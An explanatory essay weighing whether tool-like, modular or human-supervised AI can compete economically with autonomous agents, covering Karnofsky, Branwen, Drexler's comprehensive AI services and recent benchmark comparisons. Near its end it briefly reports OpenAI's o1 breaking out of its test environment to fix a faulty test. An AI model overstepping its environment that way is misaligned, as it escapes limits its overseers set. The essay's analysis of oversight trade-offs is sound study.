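# Can modular or human-supervised AI stay economically competitive with autonomous agents?

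## The argument that markets push AI towards autonomy, and what a reply must show

Companies that use artificial intelligence have to decide how much of the work a person still approves. An AI system can give its results to someone who acts on them, or it can carry out the work itself and report when it has finished. Some writers on AI safety prefer to keep a person in charge, because that person can reject a bad proposal before it does harm. The usual objection is economic. People are slow and expensive, so a company that removes them will undersell a company that keeps them, and competition will force companies to give up their preference for safety. The strength of this objection depends largely on how often the systems err, how much an error costs and how much human review costs, all of which can be measured at least roughly.

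### The terms, applied to an insurance claim

Suppose a driver sends her insurer photographs of a dented door and a repair bill for $1,400. *Tool AI* produces information or proposals and leaves every action to a person. For this claim, it compares the photographs with the bill and recommends a payment of $1,250, and a claims handler decides and sends the money. An *agent* chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Given the goal of settling the claim, it writes to the garage for a missing invoice, looks up the policy, decides how much to pay, sends the money and closes the file.

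An *AI service* is a system that delivers a bounded result for a task within bounded time and resources. It might, for example, estimate damage from three photographs within a minute. *Bounded autonomy* is freedom to act alone within fixed limits on task, time, permissions or spending. An insurer might let its system pay any claim below $500 and pass all others to a human claims handler.

The phrases about a "loop" come from control engineering and, later, from arguments about weapons. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds "human in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA. He cites Human Rights Watch for the now familiar three-way division, made in 2012, of robots into those that fire only on a human command, those that an operator can override, and those that need no human input. In the insurance office, with a human *in* the loop, the system prepares the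 payment and waits for a handler to approve it. With a human *on* the loop, the payment goes out at five o'clock unless a supervisor watching the queue stops it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody checks the payment before it goes out, although an auditor may read the files afterwards.

These labels depend on which process one has in mind. In DiNapoli's example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car, but on the loop for keeping a set distance from the car ahead, which the driver only monitors. Similarly, a claims handler who approves each payment is in the loop for payments, but may be out of it for the damage estimates used to set them. The labels also don't determine how much the person can do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) stresses that human-in-the-loop set-ups involve many design decisions and often fail for reasons outside the human's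 control.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

The proposal to keep advanced AI as a tool goes back to Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI for assuming that any highly capable AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to follow it, ask for another or ignore it. He argued that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would do best by some measure. The tool then displays that action and its likely consequences, while the agent carries it out. Programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all existing software, and Karnofsky saw no reason why they couldn't in an AI more capable than any person. He thought the result would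 be very useful and much safer than an agent.

He considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to outrun their rivals. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, and that the remedy was security against such people. That answer fits a reckless laboratory better than an insurer. A company that lets software settle claims for dented doors to save on handlers' wages is not reckless by any normal standard. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread on the proposal, pointed to trading algorithms, autopilots and guided missiles as cases where speed and capability had already favoured machines that act.

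Karnofsky later gave the distinction less weight. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled once thinking it a likely reason why AI experts seemed unworried by the risks, and said he had changed his view. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds a technical reason. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

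### Branwen's reply: outcomes and speed

The fullest case against tool AI is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Its economic half rests partly on the claim that customers want results rather than advice. A driver wants to reach her destination, and accepts directions only while she has to do the driving. An investor wants a profit, and has little use for even excellent advice about a share to hold for a few microseconds. Similarly, an insurance claimant wants her money and the insurer wants a closed file, so a recommendation is useless to both until somebody acts on it.

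That somebody takes time, and here Branwen relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. Let the human step take a share *h* of the time that a task now needs, and let everything else become *s* times faster. The task then takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* of its old time, which gives

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the gain never exceeds 1/*h*. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, *h* is 0.5, and the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, whatever it spends on the algorithm. A rival without an overseer has no such limit. Branwen was therefore not much surprised by the debacle at the trading firm Knight Capital, because no firm in that business can keep many people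 in its decision loops and stay profitable, so when a program goes wrong, losses mount while the staff are still looking for the cause.

The pressure to remove human approval also grows as the software improves. Suppose a claim takes an hour to process, including six minutes for a handler's approval. Removing the handler makes the process about 11% faster. Once the software's share of the work falls from 54 minutes to six, removing the handler doubles the speed. When it falls to 36 seconds, removing the handler makes the process eleven times as fast. Branwen argues that by then a company may benefit from replacing the person with an AI that is worse in many respects, as long as it is cheaper or faster.

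But Amdahl's law concerns the time that a single task takes. An insurer with a long queue can hire more handlers to work in parallel, so the six minutes add to its wage bill but don't limit how many claims it can settle. Extra overseers don't help a trading firm, because each trade must still wait for its own approval. The law is therefore close to decisive where a moment's delay destroys the value of an action, but for most office work the issue is the cost of extra staff. Hiring enough overseers can also be hard. Branwen gives the example of the US Air Force, which found it extremely difficult to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that operational pressure was slowly turning the overseers into rubber stamps.

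Keeping a person in the loop can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", human players team up with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human partner mostly picked among moves the program suggested, but still contributed a good deal. According to Branwen, from around 2007 human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. He adds that people who merely supervise lose the skill they would need to catch an error, as happens to drivers who follow satellite navigation. But chess suits this argument unusually well, because both players can see the whole board, the rules never change and every game has a clear result. A disputed insurance claim has none of these features, and the handler may know something that is not in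 the file.

### Branwen's reply: better inference

In the other half of the essay, Branwen makes the more ambitious argument that a tool would lose to an agent even as an adviser. An agent can always decline to act and merely report, so the best agent can never do worse than the best tool, and it will do better where actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn where acting does not help, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

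The argument relies mostly on examples from statistics and machine learning in which a system that chooses what to observe or try learns more from the same effort. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled, based on how much it would learn from them. On a toy problem, this cuts the number of labelled examples needed for an error rate ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). At an error rate of 1%, ignoring constants, the number falls from 100 to fewer than ten. Experimenters who analyse a trial as the results come in can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design requires. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from human games, but needed self-play to improve from professional to superhuman strength.

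Branwen's explanation is that records of competent people at work leave out the worst mistakes, so a system trained only on those records has no examples of the situations that follow such mistakes. A claims model trained only on files that were settled sensibly would have the same gap. He grants that systems with these freedoms are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

However, much of this evidence is about how developers build a system and does not settle who approves its actions afterwards. AlphaGo could learn from self-play and still display its chosen move for a person to accept or reject. The "actions" on Branwen's list include attention mechanisms, by which a neural network concentrates on some parts of its input, and no insurer would ask a handler to approve those. The argument affects human approval only where a system must act on the outside world to find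 something out, such as by writing to the garage, asking for another photograph, or trying a new form of letter on some of the customers.

Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. He allowed a tool a preset list of safe ways to collect data, and expected reviewers to stop checking particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. That is already a form of bounded autonomy, so his proposal would eventually produce something more autonomous than a strict tool. His remaining disagreement with Branwen is over how far the limits will widen.

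Branwen's proof can also be applied to human supervision. A company that can call in a person can also choose not to, so having the option cannot leave it worse off. The question is then how often the option is worth using. Branwen concedes that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters or correlated failures may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. He expects buyers to prefer agents unless they are "considerably worse", and we can calculate how much worse they would have to be.

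### What a human check is worth

The comparison that follows is plain accounting and not a published result. An AI system settles a claim correctly with probability *p*. An error that nobody catches costs the insurer *L*. Without a check, the expected cost of errors per claim is

(1 − *p*)·*L*.

Now add a reviewer. Each check costs *v* in wages and *w* in delay, and catches a share *d* of the errors. A caught error costs only *r*, the price of putting it right, while a missed one still costs *L*. The expected cost per claim becomes

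*v* + *w* + (1 − *p*)·[*d*·*r* + (1 − *d*)·*L*].

Subtracting this from the cost without a check shows that the check pays when

(1 − *p*)·*d*·(*L* − *r*) > *v* + *w*.

The left side is the most a check can be worth. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time, reviewers catch 80% of its errors, a missed error costs $1,000 and a caught one costs $50 to repair. A check is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.8 × $950, or $38. If the system improves to 99.9% accuracy and nothing else changes, that maximum falls to $0.76. A reviewer who costs the insurer $60 an hour and spends six minutes on each claim costs $6 per claim. If delay costs nothing, the reviewer saves more than he costs until the system is right about 99.2% of the time.

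The formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct decision. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, cautions that people do not always decide better than the AI, as the chess players' slips show. Adding the expected damage from such mistakes to *v* makes a check harder to justify. The formula also applies to each claim separately. At 99.9% accuracy, a check on a claim where an error would cost $50,000 is worth about $40, slightly more than the check on the $1,000 error at 95%. An insurer that follows the formula will therefore review large claims and let small ones through. Goldman Sachs appears to reason this way. One of its executives told Axios that the bank uses human "checkers", especially for sensitive work.

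Most replies to Branwen amount to a claim about one term in this inequality. If errors accumulate over long tasks, *p* is lower for a whole job than for any single step, and a check is worth more. If checking is cheap compared with doing the work, *v* is small. If someone is held responsible for mistakes, fines, lawsuits and lost customers raise *L*. The services argument is outside the inequality because its claim is that the agent is not better to begin with. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) treats agents as one class of product among many AI services that together could do everything a general agent does.

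### Three claims of different strength

"Supervised AI can compete" may mean several things, and people often cite evidence for a modest version of the claim as support for a bolder one. Here, supervised AI means any arrangement in which a person must approve the system's actions or can stop them.

The weakest claim a reply could make is that modular or human-supervised AI survives in niches. This requires the inequality to hold only for some tasks, and it very likely will hold where a single error is ruinous. Branwen's concessions about regulation and rare disasters are compatible with this claim.

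A stronger position is that supervised AI holds most of the market. A list of high-stakes cases does little to support this, because it doesn't show how much paid work is supervised and how much is not. An insurer might have staff review every claim above $20,000 and still let AI settle nine in ten claims without human review. Whether most of that insurer's work is supervised depends on whether one counts claims or money, and a forecast about "most" AI work has to specify which.

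The strongest claim is that supervised AI will hold the market permanently. Favourable evidence from today's market isn't enough to establish this, because if *L* is fixed, the value of a check falls towards zero as *p* approaches one. Something must offset that fall. Companies might hand over larger and larger decisions, so that *L* grows as errors become rarer, or AI might cut the cost of checking as quickly as it cuts the number of errors. A law could also require a person's approval whether or not it is profitable. Even then, supervision lasts only if no firm gains by abandoning it while its rivals keep it.

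## Comprehensive AI services: the case that specialised systems can do everything an agent can

Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that if a large enough collection of AI services can do everything a general agent can, buyers have no practical reason to prefer the agent. He calls the full collection *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS. On this view, an insurer would not need a single AI that could settle a whole claim by itself. If he is right, a company can keep its AI modular without becoming less competitive, and Branwen's prediction that buyers will prefer agents needs some other basis.

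Drexler argues against the kind of agent that writers on AI safety in the 2010s often imagined as *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a single system that could learn any task, rewrite itself to become more capable and pursue its own goals in the world. A program that only settles insurance claims is a much more limited agent, and Drexler counts such programs among his services. CAIS is therefore a claim about how developers will organise AI, and it doesn't settle how much of the work people will approve. For example, an insurer could connect ten specialised services and let them pay claims without anyone checking.

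### The argument in five steps

Drexler spreads the argument over several loosely connected chapters. Its steps are roughly these:

1. *Buyers want services.* A company buys AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and compares products by their scope, quality, reliability and cost. Drexler expects curiosity and old ambitions to draw some researchers towards human-like agents, but he thinks that military and economic competition do not in themselves call for them.
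2. *No single service needs every competence.* A system that drives a car doesn't need to prove theorems. Spare abilities also cost something to train and run, so developers who optimise a product for one task will tend to leave them out, just as the designers of a racing car leave out the passenger seats.
3. *Broad tasks divide into narrower ones.* A chemical company employs chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and sales staff. They train separately and mostly work separately, because each needs little of what the others know, and the people who coordinate them need only a small part of it. Drexler expects AI systems to divide work for the same reasons.
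4. *Automated research can supply a missing service.* Developing AI is also a set of tasks: defining what a product must do, designing it, testing it and improving it after release. As AI takes over these tasks, a customer with a new need can order a new service.
5. *A self-modifying general agent therefore adds little.* It would need the same abilities inside it, and the same means of developing new ones. Packing them all into one opaque system makes them harder to test and gives the buyer nothing extra.

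Automated research matters because any fixed collection of services has gaps. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile that covers some region. A request that falls between the tiles goes to a service that builds services. This service covers a wider region but responds more slowly the first time, because it has to gather data and train a new system. To find the right service for a task, software could describe both as long lists of numbers and look for the closest match. Online shops already match customers with products this way, and Drexler cites a method that finds a hundred near matches among more than ten million entries in milliseconds.

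By definition, the collection of services covers whatever an agent can do. Drexler writes that "comprehensive" in CAIS means in effect what "general" means in AGI, so anyone who claims that an agent could offer more has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. This makes the claim about abilities hard to refute but of little use to a buyer, who also cares about price, quality and speed. No definition can show that a collection of services will match a unified agent on those, and most objections to CAIS are about whether it would.

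### A design office made of services

Drexler's most detailed example is engineering design. He chose it because it looks like work for an agent: the system has to understand the physical world, make plans and talk to people about what they want. Suppose an airline wants a lighter bracket for its seats. In Drexler's architecture, the work passes through these stages:

- A conversational service turns the airline's words, sketches and references to earlier designs into an informal description.
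- A second service turns the description into a technical specification, and goes back and forth with the customer over objectives and constraints.
- A group of services at the core proposes a bracket, simulates it, scores it against the specification and tries again. The scoring includes constraints so obvious that nobody wrote them down.
- A shared library stores new designs in a form that later projects can search.
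- Screening services compare the result with competing designs before anybody builds it, and experience with the finished brackets goes back to the developers.

Separate AI-development services build and upgrade all of these components. No component has the job of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. The simulator, for example, is not tasked with getting the airline to buy the bracket. Drexler points out that human engineers organise their work in much the same way. He concludes that the structure comes from the task, so a single agent that had learned engineering would go through the same stages internally. He expects real systems to divide the work even further, because computer chips and aircraft wings require different design methods. He sees human oversight in design as a source of value and not as a delay, because the customer's corrections help define the product.

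The arrangement also makes it easy to buy independent checks. The airline can ask three design services for competing proposals and a fourth to look for flaws, just as engineering firms already use outside reviewers.

But design suits Drexler's argument unusually well because its product is a document. Handling an insurance claim, by contrast, ends with a payment that a person or a program has to send. The bracket example supports the claim that AI can plan at a very high level without acting on its plans, but it doesn't show whether companies will want AI to stop there.

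### Drexler's concessions

Drexler concedes that some services are bounded agents and that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe general agents. He also acknowledges that services working together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he calls for more research on how to prevent this.

He even expects somebody to build AGI unless others prevent it. Many people want to, and advanced services would make it easier, since a customer could order the components or commission the research. He claims only that AGI would add little value beyond the services already on sale by then. This is much weaker than predicting that companies will not use agents, and it is consistent with an insurer handing whole claims to a bounded agent.

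### Do broad tasks divide cleanly?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, accepts an important part of it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He finds it plausible that services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that outdoes people at nearly everything. He mainly doubts the third step, dividing broad tasks into narrow ones. To write his critique, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, reading and general knowledge, that changed as he wrote. He could not see how to split this work between a service that understands an idea and another that writes essays about it.

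Claims handling has the same difficulty. An experienced handler may suspect fraud because the tone of a letter, the angle of a photograph and the date of the policy look odd together, although none would be odd alone. If one service passes on only a summary of the letter, and another passes on only a repair cost estimated from the photograph, the tone and the angle are lost and no service can compare them with the policy date.

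Ngo allows that a powerful AI might have distinct parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each part does. He thinks researchers aren't clever enough to know the best internal structure for a mind, so a system that learns its own structure will outperform one that has to use theirs. But if Drexler dropped the requirement that each service perform a known task, every lobe of a human brain would count as a service, and calling something a service would no longer be a reason to think it safe.

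Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar view from the history of machine learning. In a comment that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Shah argues from this history that *end-to-end* training works better than a structured approach wherever developers can use it. In end-to-end training, developers adjust the whole system at once to improve its final output, without designing the stages in between. By 2019 this method had already overtaken structured approaches in computer vision and language processing, and Shah thought robotics was going the same way. He expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he expected unified agents to outperform them at most tasks later.

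Shah has since refined this into a prediction about timing. He now expects unified systems to do better than structured ones at each task once they have enough data, computing power and model size, with harder tasks requiring more. At any given time, the hardest tasks that anyone can automate will need a structured system. As resources grow, unified systems will take over those tasks and structured systems will move on to harder ones. If he is right, there will be customers for modular AI, but it will not keep any particular line of business for long. He expects this pattern to hold until AI is somewhat beyond human level, and makes no prediction after that. He also limits the prediction to situations like those in the training data, and thinks that structured systems cope better with unfamiliar ones, such as those an insurer might face after an unprecedented flood.

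Drexler answers that end-to-end training needs an "end", meaning a single measure of success, and a general system would have many. It would have to hold a conversation, steer a car and do research, each with different inputs and a different standard of good performance. He also argues that a component learns its subject better when it is trained outside any one application. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely see a child run after a ball, but a general model of human behaviour could learn this from playgrounds, where it is common.

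Drexler's evidence that machines divide labour spontaneously is less helpful to him. He describes a translation system from 2017 in which a managing component sends pieces of each sentence to a few small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. These networks started out alike and specialised during a single training process. Drexler himself calls the resulting specialisms "peculiar". No engineer had defined them, and no customer could buy one separately or test it against a written description. The example supports Ngo at least as well as Drexler, since it shows a unified system developing a division of labour that people would not have designed.

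In a later email exchange with Shah, Drexler argued that direct links between fields such as organic chemistry, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek are sparse by nature. Shah suspected that they only look sparse to human minds, which can't hold much at once. Drexler also suggested that services could exchange information as lists of numbers that no person can read, and that developers could jointly train services that often work together. This might well close the gap in performance. Shah responded that the more tightly developers join the services, the harder it becomes to tell what information each one has, and being able to tell was much of the reason for wanting separate services.

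### Hanson's lumps

Hanson sees this as a disagreement about how "lumpy" tasks are. A lump is a set of tasks that would cost much more if separate services did them than if one service did them all. Everyone in the debate agrees that the connections between services are easier to inspect than their insides, so large lumps would be bad for safety.

He compares the problem with a company's choice between making something itself and buying it. Companies tend to make things that need close coordination with their central decisions or are hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. An insurer can easily buy the translation of a letter, because both sides know what a good translation is, but it would struggle to write a contract for "noticing that something is wrong with this claim", so this judgement is more likely to belong to a lump.

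Hanson expects the lumps to be modest. Marx and Engels predicted that a few giant firms would take over each industry, but he notes that most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would grow so large. He sees a similar mistake among novice programmers, who overestimate how easily they can build large programs without much structure. The best machine-learning systems of the time already had plenty of structure, and he expects systems of much wider scope to need more.

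The comparison with firms helps identify which tasks belong together, but it is less useful as a forecast. Large firms are held back partly because managers can't know everything their staff know, and because staff have their own interests. Copies of a single AI model have the same training, and they may be able to share far more information than two departments can. If so, the most efficient group of tasks to combine could be much larger for AI than for human organisations.

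### Who puts the services together?

Ngo argues that Drexler faces a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. An insurer using weak services mainly takes a commercial risk, but with strong ones it may accept the inconvenience of a modular system and get little safety in return.

The dilemma is sharpest for the service in charge of the others. Somebody or something has to take each new request, decide which services to use, and follow the work until it is finished. A fixed procedure may be enough for simple requests. Ngo argues that an overseer able to handle any request would need a broad understanding of the world and plans that run for as long as the project does, which makes it very like the agent that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary. He guesses that Drexler would build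 the overseer from bounded services as well. The disagreement then returns to how much is lost by dividing the work, in this case management, which is among the harder kinds to divide.

Ngo also doubts the second step's assumption that keeping competences separate saves money. People use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If a hundred services all need to read, reason and know how the world works, building those abilities once is probably cheaper. It would be cheaper still if the resulting system could learn a new task as quickly as a person does, because nobody would have to order a new service and wait for it.

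Even if services come first, he expects companies to combine them and remove the people. A chief executive who can't improve on the strategy one AI proposes, or on the way another carries it out, has no further function, and the company may end up with one large system told to "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous, though he expects senior people to keep making the strategic decisions. The writer Peter McCluskey considers a milder pressure to remove people. If they have to check each part of a plan to cure cancer, the cure might arrive hours or months later than it would from an unsupervised agent. McCluskey could not think of a realistic case in which such a delay would give people a strong incentive to use the agent, but this one came close enough to unsettle him.

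Drexler suggests that integrating services into a general agent adds complexity, but the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why the agent should be any harder to build than the services. Dai proposed connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and giving the pair access to the internet. Shah replied that the long-term goal would then belong to the plan and not to either service, so a person could read the plan and reject it. Dai pointed out that someone in a hurry could remove that step and have the planner write for the machine alone. Shah agreed that Drexler's arguments on this point were not strong enough to convince everyone. This is a real weakness of the modular design, which makes a human check convenient but does not stop a customer from leaving it out.

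### One general model, adapted to many tasks

These writers all made their arguments before *foundation models* changed the debate. Developers train one such model on a very broad range of data and then *fine-tune* it, giving it a small amount of further training for a particular job. Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on the language model GPT-2.

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett proposed revising CAIS to take account of this. He had understood the report to describe developers training a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest, so that automation spreads slowly through the economy. He used invented figures to illustrate how a general model changes this. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, automating a thousand tasks costs $1,000 trillion. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and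 adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but a thousand tasks cost just under $2 trillion in total, or about $2 billion each.

The saving depends on how much of the cost the tasks have in common. If that share is *c*, the average cost over *n* tasks falls to

(1 − *c*) + *c*/*n*

of the cost of building each system from scratch. In Barnett's example *c* is 99.9%, so the average keeps falling towards a thousandth of the original cost. If *c* were only 50%, it could never fall below half, and separate development would remain a reasonable choice for many tasks. The success of foundation models suggests that *c* is high for a wide range of work, which is what Ngo's argument about shared faculties would lead one to expect.

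Barnett thought many parts of the model still held, perhaps including its core. General models cost more to run than specialised ones, so companies have a reason to adapt and compress them for each job. A translation service can use a small model, but an AI doing a chief executive's work might need to be as general as possible. He also expected that automation would arrive more suddenly and that only a few firms could afford the underlying models.

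His revision makes the fourth step of Drexler's argument more plausible, because a new service becomes quick and cheap to produce, but it weakens the second. A service may not need every competence, but the cheapest way to build it may be to start from a model that has most of them. Drexler wrote in 2019 that an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle, but a translation service that runs on a lightly adapted general model may well be able to plan one. The services also inherit the shared model's faults, as Barnett noted. If an insurer's claims service and the service that checks its work come from the same model, they may make the same mistake, so the check is less reliable than it seems.

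Drexler reassessed his report in 2023. He thought its abstract model fitted the present quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had expected. He had pictured specialised systems behind specialised services, but a single technology could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general abilities can support focused roles, since developers still adapted and instructed the models for particular jobs. He admitted, though, that the new models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a general agent must be more complex than a set of services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them.

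He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable organisation of task-focused ones. *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a sympathetic guide to his more recent work, lists among his themes the prospect that small models working together will beat large ones at narrow tasks. Some researchers have tested that claim with measurements.

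In 2023, Drexler also predicted that the most versatile services would interpret what people want, coordinate other models, and become the functional equivalent of general agents that share their users' aims. He expected people to find these services easier to direct, monitor and correct than a unitary agent because of how developers had built them. A customer would still find such a service hard to tell apart from an agent, since she asks for a result and receives it in both cases. This version of the CAIS argument defends a way of building AI, and a company could accept all of it without approving any of the individual steps a service takes.

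### Training by acting, working within limits

Drexler's report also answers Branwen's claim, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they learn by acting. Drexler grants that AI may have to learn this way, perhaps with few restrictions on what it tries. Researchers had already rewarded agents in simulated worlds for seeking new experiences, a form of "curiosity", because it helped them find solutions they would otherwise have missed. But an AI that learned by exploring does not have to explore once deployed. Developers can let it act freely in a simulation, stop the training, and sell the result for a bounded job.

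Self-driving cars show how this can work. They send their experience to a central laboratory, which trains and tests a new version of the software and sends it to every car, rather than each car learning separately. With *N* cars, the laboratory gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need. If it promptly corrects every new kind of error, any particular car has at most a 1/*N* chance of being the one to suffer it. An insurer with a thousand branch offices could work in the same way. When a garage invents a new kind of false invoice, one office loses money, and the next version of the software protects the other 999. If each office had a separate agent that learned only from its own claims, every office would have to be cheated before its agent learned to detect the trick.

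So a system can be trained as an autonomous agent without being used as one, which answers most of Branwen's examples, including AlphaGo. Language models weakened his argument further, at least for a time, because they had acquired broad knowledge of the world with little or no learning through action, as Drexler noted in 2023.

The reply is weaker where a system has to learn on the job. Shah objected in 2019 that a system can keep learning or planning after its official training ends, for example if it has a memory it can write to. A claims agent does this on a small scale when it writes to a garage, reads the answer and changes its approach. It will find things out more slowly if the company makes it wait for the next software release, or for a person to approve each letter. The company then has to decide whether the information is worth the risk of letting the agent seek it on its own.

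A second difficulty is that training may make AIs more driven and agent-like. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this tends to happen as developers train AIs to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants it. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. Drexler had taken comfort from language models that learned mostly by reading, but this reassurance did not last long, since OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning. One such incident can't show how common the behaviour is, but it does show that developers cannot assume a system will stay within the bounds of its task. Drexler would probably agree up to a point, since he warned that human-like learning in open environments has its own risks. The practical remedy is to use the software around the model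 to limit what it can do, for instance by withholding access to the payment system.

The reply also doesn't address the other half of Branwen's case, which is about customers who want results and rivals who act faster. A company that has bought a highly capable model for bounded work can usually give it wider powers without retraining it. The insurer that lets its system pay claims below $500 can raise that limit to $5,000 in an afternoon, and whether it does will depend on how often the system fails and how much the failures cost.

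## Specialised systems against general models: the measured results

Drexler and his critics had few measurements in 2019, since no general model could yet do the work of many services. Researchers can now compare specialised systems with general models, but they use "specialised" to describe three different designs. An insurer could buy a *narrow model*, a small model trained for a few jobs such as reading repair invoices. It could build a *fixed workflow*, in which ordinary software sets the order of steps and calls a general model to read the invoice and then estimate the damage. It could also set up a *team of agents*, several copies of a general model with roles such as investigator, policy expert and manager. Good results for one design are not evidence for the other two, because a fixed workflow can use the largest model on the market and a team of agents can work without a fixed order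 of steps.

### Narrow models

Belcak and colleagues argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that companies should stop sending every request from an agent to one large general model, because most of these requests are fairly simple and a small model could handle them. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models by default, and large ones for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and very long documents. An insurer that followed this advice would use a small model to copy the date from an invoice and a large one to decide whether the claim looks fraudulent.

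A small model looks less attractive when it has to do a whole job alone. *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (2025) compared models on a multi-step physics analysis. The smaller models and the open-weight ones (which anyone can download) cost less but were substantially less reliable. A low price per attempt can also understate the cost of a correct answer. ARC Prize, which runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, reported that the best entry in its 2025 contest solved 24% of the puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle attempted, which comes to about $0.83 per puzzle solved.

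Whether a cheaper model saves money depends on what its extra errors cost. If it costs Δ*c* less per task and its success rate is lower by Δ*p*, it pays only when

Δ*c* > Δ*p*·*L*,

where *L* is again the loss from an error that nobody catches. Suppose a small model settles a claim for 1 cent with 94% accuracy, and a large one does it for 20 cents with 95% accuracy. The small model saves 19 cents but makes one more error in every hundred claims, so it is worth using only where an error costs less than $19. Most errors in settling a claim cost more than that. Narrow models therefore have their best prospects where they are as accurate as general ones, where mistakes are cheap, or where other software catches the mistakes.

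### Fixed workflows around a general model

Dividing a job into pieces can help models of any size. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared six models at generating workflows for a company's software platform. When the models generated each workflow piece by piece, between 74.1% and 97.8% of the results had a valid structure. Four of the six models exceeded 90%, and none had done so before the work was divided. However, this measure counts any output the platform can read and display, even if it does the wrong thing. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, was the slowest and most expensive of the six, so open-weight models are not necessarily cheaper.

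Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, provide the cleanest comparison of the effect of fixing the order of work. They translated programs from COBOL, an old language that banks and governments still use, into the modern language Python. Both versions of their system had the same models, prompts and tools, but ordinary code set the order of the steps, the tests and the retries in one version, while the model made those decisions in the other.

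The fixed workflow used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens (the text fragments that models read and write, and suppliers charge for) per successful translation. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its programs matched the original output on slightly more tests, 96.9% against 96.4%, and its worst runs were less bad. But the free-running version more often produced a program that passed every test, in 93.7% of runs against 91.0% with the same model, and it also led with the other two models. Lwin and Kumar conclude that fixed workflows save money "without reducing translation quality". A bank that needs its programs to pass every test might disagree, because the free-running version had between 16% and 30% fewer runs that fell short of that standard.

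*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for the free-running design. It compared two designs on a 55-step insurance claims procedure. In one, external software tracked the conversation and gave the model instructions for one step at a time. In the other, the free-running design, the model received the whole procedure and managed itself. Both used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each handled 200 simulated claims. The design with external software failed on 17% of claims and the free-running design on 5%. The free-running design also failed less often in travel booking and technical support.

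The self-managing version cost 22 cents per claim instead of 17, because the model had to reread the entire procedure at every turn. By the accounting used for narrow models, the extra five cents is worth paying if a failed conversation costs the insurer more than about 41 cents. These results call for caution because AI played the customers and Claude graded the conversations. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 regraded them, the self-managing version lost most of its advantage in sounding natural, but it still did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and the workflow did better in none.

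The two experiments differ in what the software had to decide. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that code should control every loop, branch and stopping point, because a model picks its next step from a probability distribution and will sometimes pick wrongly. Code control works well for COBOL, where a branch depends on something a program can check, such as whether a test has passed. In the claims procedure, a branch might depend on whether the customer has explained enough, which only a model or a person can judge. The workflow made these judgements one at a time, and a wrong classification at the start led to the wrong questions, the wrong decision on coverage and an unresolved claim.

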